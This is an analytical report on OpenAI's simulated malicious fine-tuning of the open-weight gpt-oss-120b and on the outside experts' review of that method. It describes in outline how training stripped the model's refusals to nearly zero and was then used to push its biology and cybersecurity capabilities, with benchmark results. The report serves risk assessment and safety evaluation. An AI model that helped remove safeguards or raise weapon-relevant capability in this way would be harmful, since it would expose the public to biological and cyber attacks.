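# The external expert review of OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning analysis for gpt-oss

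## The gpt-oss release and the question put to outside reviewers

gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are two language models that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released on 5 August 2025 for anyone to download. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers took the larger model and trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They wanted to know whether an attacker could do the same once the files were public. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, named the procedure malicious fine-tuning, fine-tuning being the further training of a finished model on narrower material. Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang) read an early draft of that paper and recommended changes. OpenAI later published a partial account of which recommendations it had adopted and which it had declined.

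### The models and their weights

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. OpenAI runs most of its models on its own computers, so customers can use them without having access to the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and change them. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025) explains that a fully open-source model would also give access to the source code, training data and methods. OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but did not release the training data.

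According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which reports the models' design and safety tests, the larger model has about 117 billion parameters and the smaller about 21 billion. They use only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion of these, respectively, to process each token (a word or piece of a word), so both take relatively little computation to run. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor, while gpt-oss-20b needs about 16 GB of memory, which a good laptop has. Both are text-only reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On standard tests of mathematics, science and coding, the larger model came close to o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI was then offering through its service.

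The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019 (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025), though the company had released other kinds of open models, such as Whisper and CLIP, in between. Competition strongly influenced the change. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reports that in January 2025, after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness.

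### Why safety training does not settle the risk

OpenAI filtered some hazardous material, especially material related to biological weapons, out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, then trained the models to refuse harmful requests. When a company hosts a model, refusals are one of several safeguards, because the company can also screen requests, monitor for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts.

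None of that applies to someone who has downloaded the weights. The refusals come from training, and more training can remove them. The same person can also train the model to be better at the harmful task than it was at release. OpenAI cannot patch the copy or revoke access to it, and may never learn that the copy exists.

The company had made this argument itself well before gpt-oss. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It wrote that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware and OpenAI could not have stopped them. OpenAI also explained in the comment that it had released GPT-2 in stages because it worried about uses such as phishing emails, and had published the full weights only after seeing no significant misuse.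 It put GPT-3 behind a paid interface in 2020, partly so that it could restrict access if harmful uses turned up.

So a test of the model as released provides rather little evidence about what it might do under an attacker's control. It is more useful to estimate what the model can do after a capable attacker has modified it, and OpenAI already had a policy that called for such an estimate.

### The Preparedness Framework

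OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's published policy for tracking and limiting severe risks from its models. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, applied to gpt-oss. It defines harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The policy covers three areas of capability, called Tracked Categories, and defines two levels in each, High and Critical, of which only High mattered for gpt-oss. A model with High capability could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability would open a new kind of route.

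| Tracked Category | What a model with High capability can do |
|---|---|
| Biological and Chemical | Give "novices", people with only a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice |
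| AI Self-improvement | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assigned to each of them would have done in 2024 |

These definitions concern real-world effects, which no benchmark measures directly. OpenAI therefore runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the level. It then makes what its policy calls a holistic judgment on all the evidence. The tests are meant to approximate everything that the relevant adversary could get out of the model. How far the testing should go depends on the access that adversary will have. For example, the policy mentions fine-tuning the model when OpenAI intends to release the weights. According to the policy, any one-time effort of this kind gives a lower bound on what people may later achieve.

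OpenAI can still release a model after a finding of High, but it must have safeguards in place that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For misuse, the policy describes three sorts: the model resists attempts to make it help, the company monitors use and intervenes, or only trustworthy people get access. None of these seems likely to hold once anyone can download the weights, because OpenAI could not monitor use or vet users, and an attacker could train away the model's refusals. Filtering the training data might still help to some degree. The safety case for gpt-oss therefore had to rest on the claim that the model was not capable enough to need such safeguards, even after an attacker's best efforts, and so it relied heavily on one measurement of that capability.

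### Who decides, and where outside experts come in

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, reviews the test results. It can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper investigation. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair.

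The SAG's role is advisory. Leadership makes the final decision on every release, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's policy explicitly allows leadership to decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), itself an advisory body, "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on the evidence it receives, and it considers any such opinion along with other information. In a separate clause, OpenAI promises to arrange testing by outsiders when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". Neither clause required OpenAI to consult anyone about its fine-tuning method, and the clause on expert opinion does not require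 it to follow or publish the advice.

OpenAI chose two organisations and one academic:

- METR is a research nonprofit that measures how well advanced AI systems carry out long and difficult tasks on their own. OpenAI has used its evaluations for other releases, among them GPT-5.
- SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on preventing biological catastrophes, and it created the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. It had a second job on gpt-oss as well, since OpenAI also engaged it to test the model directly on biological tasks.
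- Daniel Kang is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who has studied how AI agents find and exploit security flaws in software.

What all three did together was a methodology review: they assessed how OpenAI had tested the model and did not repeat the fine-tuning themselves.

### From the first statement to the last account

The relevant dates run over some twenty months.

- **27 March 2024.** The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, had asked for views on models with widely available weights. In its reply OpenAI said that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include modifying the model in the ways a malicious party feasibly could, fine-tuning among them. The gpt-oss model card quotes this passage as the basis for its approach.
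- **31 March 2025.** Altman announced that an open-weight reasoning model would arrive "in the coming months". He said that OpenAI would evaluate it under the Preparedness Framework like any other model, and, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* (2025) quotes him, would "do extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release". Version 2 of the framework followed two weeks later.
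- **10 June 2025.** Altman put the release off for the first time. It had been due before the end of June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*, and would now come later in the summer. The reason had nothing to do with safety: in the post that ASCII.jp (2025) reproduces, Altman wrote that the research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing" and needed longer.
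- **11 July 2025.** With the launch planned for the following week, Altman postponed it again, this time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and gave no new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, made the same point in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025): "This one can't be deprecated."
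- **5 August 2025.** OpenAI released both models, together with the model card and the paper on malicious fine-tuning. The card names the three reviewers and summarises their recommendations.
- **23 October 2025.** METR published its own account of the review, which OpenAI had read and approved under a nondisclosure agreement.
- **19 November 2025.** OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described the gpt-oss review as an example of how the company uses methodology reviews in general, and gave its reasons for preferring one here.

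OpenAI spent the extra weeks of the July delay on safety work of some kind. Neither the model card nor METR's account connects the delay with the outside review, so it is unknown how much of that time went into acting on the reviewers' recommendations.

### The two questions

OpenAI first tested the version of gpt-oss-120b it planned to release and found that it did not reach the indicative thresholds for High capability in any of the three Tracked Categories. For the reasons above, this test was not enough, so OpenAI set out two further questions in its model card.

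One question was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b until it reached High capability in the biological and chemical category or in cybersecurity. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement because it saw a plausible chance of reaching High only in the other two. It also limited the exercise to the larger model. It assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a large computing budget. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed the results and concluded that the model fell short of High in both categories even after this fine-tuning.

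OpenAI wanted outside help with this question. It later called it the "core safety question" of the launch, and METR describes its task in nearly the same terms, as reviewing the methods and results that would help determine whether a malicious actor could push the model past the framework's thresholds. METR adds that it did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights. A reviewer could therefore approve of the method and still think the release was a bad idea, or the reverse.

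The other question was whether releasing gpt-oss-120b would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology, the field in which the model had proved strongest. This is a question about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models make possible. The Preparedness Framework discusses marginal risk for a different situation, in which another developer has already released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards and OpenAI is considering whether to relax its own. OpenAI chose to make the comparison for gpt-oss-120b even though it had judged the model to be below High. It again answered no, although Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities". They report that the results as a whole contributed to the decision to release.

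In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the early commentator thezvi interpreted the pair as an absolute limit and a relative one. He thought this was the right rule for anyone set on releasing weights, provided that different answers would really have stopped the release. He was less comfortable with how the relative limit could loosen over time. Each developer may match whatever the least careful one has already released and go slightly further, as long as the step isn't "substantial", and then the next developer can do the same.

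The baseline changed while OpenAI was working. The company first compared gpt-oss-120b mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, but two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out partway through. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art relies on those two. Goldman reported that the company had declined to compare gpt-oss's general performance with Chinese open models when presenting it to the press, but it could not answer the biology question without them.

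## How OpenAI simulated a malicious fine-tuner and what it measured

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, to find out how capable an attacker could make it. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further for biology and, separately, for cybersecurity. They compared the resulting models with human experts, open-weight models from other companies, and o3, a stronger reasoning model that OpenAI offered only through its own service. The argument depends mostly on the comparison with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High capability, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that did no better than o3 should be below High as well.

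### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues put the computing budget of their skilled, well-equipped attacker at around seven figures in US dollars. They assume the attacker can do a lot of additional training on gpt-oss but has neither the expertise nor the computing power to build a model of that level from scratch.

On computing power alone, the assumed attacker seems to fall only a little short of an organisation that could train its own model. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, that comes to about 4.2 million dollars, also a seven-figure sum. The estimate leaves out failed runs, staff and data, and expertise is probably harder to get than computing power.

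The analysis does not cover better-resourced actors. METR (2025) gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the weights for others to build on. Such a company might accidentally raise the model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider whether gpt-oss would pose a risk in that case.

Wallace and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well. They trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with the same system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and kept it at its highest reasoning setting throughout. Because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, they expected gains in particular areas but no dramatic change in general ability. They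 do not report how long the runs lasted or what they cost, so it is unclear how much of the hypothetical budget they spent.

### Taking away the refusals

The first kind of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. After OpenAI mildly adjusted the training settings, the model's refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, while it kept its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. OpenAI tested this anti-refusal version of gpt-oss in its own right and also used it to represent the least an attacker would do.

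On one test of long-form questions about biological threats, the released version scored 0% because it declined to answer, while the anti-refusal version scored 62.5%. The training had not taught the model enough biology to explain the difference. These scores illustrate why Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier open-weight releases, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, for estimating harm from how often the released model refuses. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, open-source software for testing other open-weight models in the same way, defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

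### Training for biology

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. The training data combined public question sets in biology and chemistry, browsing tasks from OpenAI's Deep Research product, the anti-refusal data and several internal sets. One internal set, which OpenAI made with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, covered tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory know-how that people rarely write down. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of this data probably took more expertise than a novice has, which helps if the aim is an upper bound on what a novice could achieve.

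In early experiments, gpt-oss lagged furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI therefore built a data set by having o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to identify the errors, as a reviewer had urged.

Four internal benchmarks measured the result:

- **Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting** consists of multiple-choice questions that should be obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the procedure.
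- **Gryphon Free Response** asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Another language model grades them against detailed rubrics.
- **ProtocolQA**, in OpenAI's open-ended version, has 108 questions. Each one introduces a serious mistake into a published laboratory protocol, describes the failed result and asks for the correction.
- **TroubleshootingBench** does something similar with 52 protocols that PhD scientists had used themselves and that cannot be found online. OpenAI reported it for the first time with gpt-oss.

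Wallace and colleagues report the following scores, in per cent. The tuned gpt-oss had all the training described above and could browse. o3 could also browse and had anti-refusal training. The three rival models were not fine-tuned and could not browse.

| Benchmark | Expert baseline | gpt-oss before | gpt-oss tuned | o3 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen 3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
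| Tacit Knowledge | 80 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 |
| Gryphon Free Response | about 20 | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 |
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

The expert baselines were calculated in different ways. On tacit knowledge, the 80% baseline is the score for a group of experts when their most common answer counts as the group's answer. OpenAI reports that an individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model in the table beat that. The TroubleshootingBench baseline is the 80th percentile of 12 experts. For ProtocolQA, the paper describes 54% as the 80th percentile, but the model card calls it a consensus score and gives a median of 42%. The tuned model scored well below both figures.

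On tacit knowledge, nearly all the gain came with browsing. The anti-refusal version scored 67.0%, browsing raised the score to 75.4%, and the extra biology data added only 0.3 points. On ProtocolQA, which tests a skill the researchers had specifically tried to improve, the anti-refusal training seems to have lowered the score from 26.5% to 22.5%. Browsing and the extra biology data then raised it to 28.2%, 1.7 points above where it had started.

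That small gain can mean that gpt-oss was already near its limit or that the training was not good enough to reach it, and the scores don't show which. Wallace and colleagues tried giving the model more computation when it answered, by having many copies answer a multiple-choice question independently and taking the most popular choice. This brought no improvement, which is some evidence that gpt-oss was already near its limit, though it tests only one rather simple way of using more computation.

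The paper is also slightly inconsistent about how the tuned gpt-oss compares with o3 on tacit knowledge. Its text puts gpt-oss one point ahead, but its main figure shows it 1.2 points behind, and the model card ranks o3 first too. A difference this small is probably noise.

### SecureBio's results and the two accounts of them

SecureBio reviewed the method and also tested the model. Wallace and colleagues report results from four of its automated benchmarks: the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test with 101 questions, and World-Class Biology, which has 70 open-answer questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have. On average, the tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3. It also scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing, for which the researchers used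 Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1.

In the model card, by contrast, OpenAI says SecureBio found that the tuned model "remained below our OpenAI o3 models in overall reliability and depth".

The difference probably arises because the paper reports only the automated tests, while the card summarises a wider assessment that also included long-form biological design, tasks for AI agents and manual red-teaming, in which people probe a model for dangerous behaviour. The individual scores fit this explanation fairly well. Wallace and colleagues found that the tuned gpt-oss scored slightly higher than o3 on human pathogens (53.6% against 49.0%) and molecular biology (48.8% against 47.5%), both of which use multiple-response questions. On World-Class Biology, which requires written answers, o3 scored higher (54.8% against 47.9%).

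The distinction matters for the argument about High capability. The tuned gpt-oss scored at or below o3 on OpenAI's internal benchmarks, with a clear deficit on the two protocol tests, but it matched o3 on SecureBio's automated tests. The paper's abstract states only that the tuned model "underperforms" o3, which is a fair summary of the internal tests and of SecureBio's overall assessment, but not of SecureBio's automated test scores, which the paper also reports.

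The extra biology data also did not improve scores on these outside tests. A version of gpt-oss with only anti-refusal training and browsing scored 54.2% on human pathogens and 49.6% on World-Class Biology, slightly more than the fully tuned version.

### Training for cybersecurity

The cybersecurity training used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 challenges from high-school, collegiate and unclassified sets. They kept the professional set for the final test and used a public benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. The model worked in a terminal with common security-testing software and could browse the web. To keep it from looking up answers, the researchers blocked sites with solutions and any page containing a flag.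 They saw no cheating through the browser.

The harder test was a set of five cyber ranges, emulated networks in which a model must chain several steps into a complete operation. Four were easy and one was medium difficulty. OpenAI had no human scores for comparison, but expected that a cybersecurity professional could solve all five ranges and most of the capture-the-flag challenges.

| Test | gpt-oss before | gpt-oss tuned for cybersecurity | o3 |
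|---|---|---|---|
| Collegiate challenges | Second to o3 | Not reported, because it trained on them | Highest |
| Professional challenges, solved at least once in 12 attempts | Within the margin of error of the tuned model | 3 percentage points below o3 | Highest |
| Cyber ranges, without hints | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both documents report that no model solved any cyber range scenario without hints, but they differ on what happened when the models received hints in the form of a rough plan. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% unless they had hints, which implies some success with them. OpenAI reports in the model card that no model solved any scenario, with or without hints. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's are for the released one, so their numbers need not match exactly, but that would not explain a difference for o3.

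The uniform scores of 0% show that these models lacked skills a professional would have, but not whether fine-tuning brought gpt-oss any closer to having them, because a model that got halfway through an operation would score 0%, the same as one that never started.

The training helped little in cybersecurity. Anti-refusal training and browsing had produced most of the improvement in biology, but Wallace and colleagues explain that neither was of much use in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks. The tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from weaknesses in general competence that training on more security puzzles would not obviously fix: the model mismanaged its time, misread the limits of its tools, guessed at answers or gave up too early on a promising approach.

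The researchers also tried other forms of elicitation, or ways to bring out the most a model can do. They trained gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and they had the model propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. Neither method raised the score by more than four percentage points, and the researchers concluded that none of these methods would have lifted gpt-oss to o3's level. That is hard to reconcile with the model card, in which the tuned model trails o3 by only three points, unless the gains were measured from a lower starting score or did not add to those from the main training. In the card, OpenAI describes the cybersecurity results as "comparable" to o3's, which seems the safer description given error margins several points wide.

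### What 367 attempts would buy

An attacker can also simply try again. The usual measure of this is pass@k, the percentage of challenges that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how large k would have to be before gpt-oss solved 75% of the professional challenges, and they estimated it with this formula:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misinterprets a problem tends to do so again. The exponent α (alpha) corrects for this. It is 1 when attempts are independent, and when it is smaller, each new attempt adds less than the one before.

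For illustration, if p is 10% and k is 100, success is practically certain when the attempts are independent. With α at 0.5, the 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, since the square root of 100 is 10, and the chance of success drops to about 65%.

The researchers fitted the curve to gpt-oss's scores and arrived at 367 attempts. They think this many might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working in private, for example by searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention, which should deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

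The estimate is rough, and the paper calls the calculation naive. The formula assumes that the score always approaches 100% with enough attempts, but the model may never be able to solve some challenges. In that case, reaching 75% would take more than 367 attempts or might be impossible. The true number could also be lower. If better tools doubled the expected number of independent successes per attempt, the formula would cut 367 to about 184 with α at 1, and to about 92 with α at 0.5. The model card describes 16 attempts per challenge as the standard procedure. If the curve was fitted to runs of that length, the estimate extrapolates to more than twenty times as many attempts as were measured.

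The target is not quite clear either. The main text and the appendix use 75%, but the caption of the relevant figure puts the professional human level at 50%, with hundreds of attempts needed to reach it. Under the formula, a model that needs 367 attempts to reach 75% needs at most 184 to reach 50%, and fewer if its attempts are correlated. An attacker aiming only for the human level in the caption would therefore need noticeably fewer attempts than the headline number suggests.

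### From the scores to a judgment about High capability

The inference from o3 to gpt-oss depends on OpenAI's earlier judgment about how to classify o3, for which it has not published exact criteria, and on whether the benchmark scores measure the capabilities that matter.

In cybersecurity there was some room for error, because Wallace and colleagues regarded every model OpenAI had evaluated by then as well below High. Even if better methods had raised gpt-oss a few points above o3, that would not obviously have changed the conclusion.

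The tuned gpt-oss came closer to OpenAI's High capability threshold in biology. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before gpt-oss, and treated it as having High biological capability. METR describes o3 as close to that threshold and notes that o3 beat the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. The tuned gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's automated tests, so by that measure it was near the threshold too. Its ProtocolQA result is more reassuring, because it scored 11 points below o3 and would have had to nearly double its score to match the experts.

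Could a more determined attacker have closed that gap? Wallace and colleagues are candid about several ways in which they may have fallen short of the maximum:

- Their training data was fairly small and left skills out. It covered cryptography puzzles well, for example, but contained no real-world zero-days, vulnerabilities that defenders do not yet know about.
- Their scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, were basic. Other researchers had improved results with systems that keep track of progress and hand parts of a task to several agents.
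- They did not try additional pretraining, the broad first phase of training in which a model absorbs most of its knowledge. Restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out might have added more than reinforcement learning could.

The last of these seems the most serious for biology. Reinforcement learning is good at improving how a model uses its existing knowledge, but many harmful capabilities require the relevant knowledge in the first place. OpenAI had cut several biology-related data sets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half, so the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had not had this reduction, after giving both the same anti-refusal training. The two performed about equally on biology. The researchers take this as a sign that the reduction achieved little, and as a hint that an attacker would gain little by putting the data back. But a model may learn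 most of a textbook's content from half the copies, so we can't infer much from this result about the documents that OpenAI removed altogether.

Most of the benchmarks are also benign proxies, which use harmless material to measure steps that someone making a weapon would have to complete. Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, argues that a poor score on such tests is a good sign that a model poses little added risk, but that a high score is ambiguous, because a model can answer questions well and still be of limited help in a laboratory. By that reasoning, gpt-oss's poor results on the two protocol tests support OpenAI's case, while its Gryphon score of 71.5%, more than three times the expert baseline, is hard to interpret. A poor score is also good evidence only to the extent that the testers got as much out of the model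 as an attacker would.

### The comparison with other open-weight models

To assess marginal risk, Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. They gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, and concluded that on most biology benchmarks another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

This is true of individual benchmarks, but the closest rival differed from one to the next. Kimi K2 came within about a point of the tuned gpt-oss on tacit knowledge but scored only 15.4% on ProtocolQA, far below gpt-oss. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen 3 Thinking both scored higher than gpt-oss on Gryphon Free Response. Someone who wanted a single model that did reasonably well on all four tests would have done best with gpt-oss.

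On the two protocol tests, the tuned gpt-oss led its best open rival by 4.4 and 7.3 points. The researchers describe the larger lead, on TroubleshootingBench, as statistically significant, although the test has only 52 questions and the lead comes to fewer than four of them. Troubleshooting a protocol was also the skill on which o3 had fallen short of the experts, so gpt-oss added most in an area that seems to have mattered for OpenAI's own classification. It still remained well below the experts there.

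One objection to the comparison is that the researchers did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, so they compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with the others more or less as released. Equal treatment would probably have strengthened OpenAI's case, because the rivals would have scored higher and gpt-oss would have added less to what they could already do. The effect could be quite large on tacit knowledge, where browsing alone raised gpt-oss's score by about eight points.

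Unequal testing explains less of the lead on the protocol tests. Even before any tuning, and without browsing, gpt-oss was ahead of all three rivals, by 2.7 points on ProtocolQA and 4.6 on TroubleshootingBench. Tuning added only two or three points to its scores on these tests. If the rivals had gained about as much from the same treatment, gpt-oss would still have been slightly ahead, so unequal testing alone does not seem to explain its small advantage.

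Wallace and colleagues reworded their conclusion when the paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The August 2025 abstract ended by reporting that the results had contributed to the decision to release the model. In the conference version, the researchers wrote that the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". This is a claim about real-world harm, which benchmark scores alone can't establish. They list other ways models could differ, such as how easy they are to fine-tune and run or how often they make things up, but they measured none of these for this purpose. An attacker might care as much that gpt-oss-120b fits on a single graphics processor as about a few points on a test.

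The result of a marginal comparison also depends on when it is made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the gap between leading open-weight and closed models had narrowed since January 2025, and that Chinese developers had become particularly important suppliers. Anything gpt-oss added to the capabilities of open models in August 2025 would have shrunk as stronger open models appeared. Wallace and colleagues share thezvi's worry that a long series of small steps could add up, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

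### What research since then adds

OpenAI's assumption that the model's refusals would not last is the part of its analysis that has held up best. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them laborious. They also report that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

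The capability scores are harder to check. OpenAI did not release the weights of its tuned models, and it described the training only in outline. No outside group appears to have published a fine-tuning of gpt-oss for biology or cybersecurity that would confirm or contradict OpenAI's estimate. SecureBio's tests are the nearest thing to an independent check, but SecureBio tested a model that OpenAI had tuned, so its results are evidence of that model's capability and don't show whether someone else could have made a more capable one.

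As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release, so there are few similar cases to learn from. They also cite research in which fine-tuning on a few examples, combined with longer reasoning, made models much more capable than advertised. That research was not about gpt-oss, but it is a reason to be careful with a result that depends on fine-tuning having achieved little.

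The evidence since August 2025 on filtering pretraining data is mixed. Casper and colleagues read gpt-oss as a case where filtering did not work, but they contrast it with experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a joint statement of research aims, cites one such experiment, in which a model that had never seen biohazard-related text was over ten times more resistant to learning the capabilities through fine-tuning than models protected by later training. If the filters on gpt-oss worked that well, an attacker would have had to supply a lot of missing knowledge, and OpenAI's short programme of reinforcement learning would not have shown what a longer effort could do.

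Fine-tuning can also undo data filtering quickly. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* tested Evo2-7B, an open-weight model of genetic sequences whose developers had excluded certain material from its training data. Fine-tuning restored the missing capability in 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one H100 processor, and the model showed traces of the supposedly missing knowledge even before fine-tuning. Evo2 is not a language model, so the result does not transfer directly to gpt-oss, but it suggests that Wallace and colleagues left out an important test when they did not put the filtered material back.

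The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release, but it calls for a wider search than OpenAI's. It would have developers test every kind of change that someone with the weights could make, including steering a model's internal states, editing it directly, merging it with other models and using it to train another. OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning, tried imitation training and a few scaffolds in cybersecurity, and reported no results for the other methods.

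There is no agreed standard for how hard a developer should try when simulating a malicious fine-tuner. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that tests under malicious fine-tuning are still uncommon, and that it is unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering. OpenAI could show that its own serious attempt had not raised gpt-oss-120b's overall performance above o3's, but it had no accepted way to show how close that attempt had come to the model's maximum capability.

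## How the review was run: scope, materials, time and confidentiality

METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang gave their advice early enough for OpenAI to change the experiments. OpenAI decided which recommendations were in scope, chose what the reviewers read, and had to approve METR's account before METR could publish it.

### What the reviewers saw

The results that the reviewers read were for a different model. METR lists what OpenAI initially gave to all of them:

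- an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, with the fine-tuning method and preliminary results for o4-mini
- a detailed description of the training data and the specific tasks
- transcripts of the fine-tuned o4-mini working through evaluations

In the model card, OpenAI also mentions non-public details of its scaffolding and a one-hour question session with the paper's authors, where the reviewers asked for clarifications before writing their recommendations. OpenAI later called the whole exercise a "multi-week process", but neither OpenAI nor METR has said how long the reviewers had to study the material.

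o4-mini was a sensible stand-in in some ways, since its scores were close to those of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had already put o4-mini through malicious fine-tuning, so the reviewers could see what the method did to a real model. But two models can start level and gain different amounts from further training, so the o4-mini results were only a rough guide to what the method would do to gpt-oss-120b. METR writes that OpenAI ran the gpt-oss-120b experiments in light of the recommendations, which means the reviewers gave their advice before the main results existed. When METR later judged how OpenAI had responded, it worked mainly from the published paper.

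The transcripts were probably the most useful item because they help a reader tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the knowledge, refused to answer or mishandled its tools, which the score alone does not show. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) place full transcripts of internal evaluations at the most generous of three levels of disclosure to outside evaluators. They write that developers hesitate to share transcripts because these may contain hazardous details about a pathogen or reveal a weakness in a safeguard.

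### Which recommendations were in scope

OpenAI gave the reviewers guidelines. According to METR, a recommendation was in scope if it met all of these conditions:

- It would improve the elicitation of dangerous capabilities, or add evaluations or benchmarks.
- It was relevant to catastrophic risk.
- OpenAI could implement it within 14 business days, using data it could obtain.

The limit of fourteen business days, just under three weeks, applied to OpenAI's work on a recommendation, not to the reviewers' own time. It makes some sense because a company preparing a release wants advice it can use before the launch.

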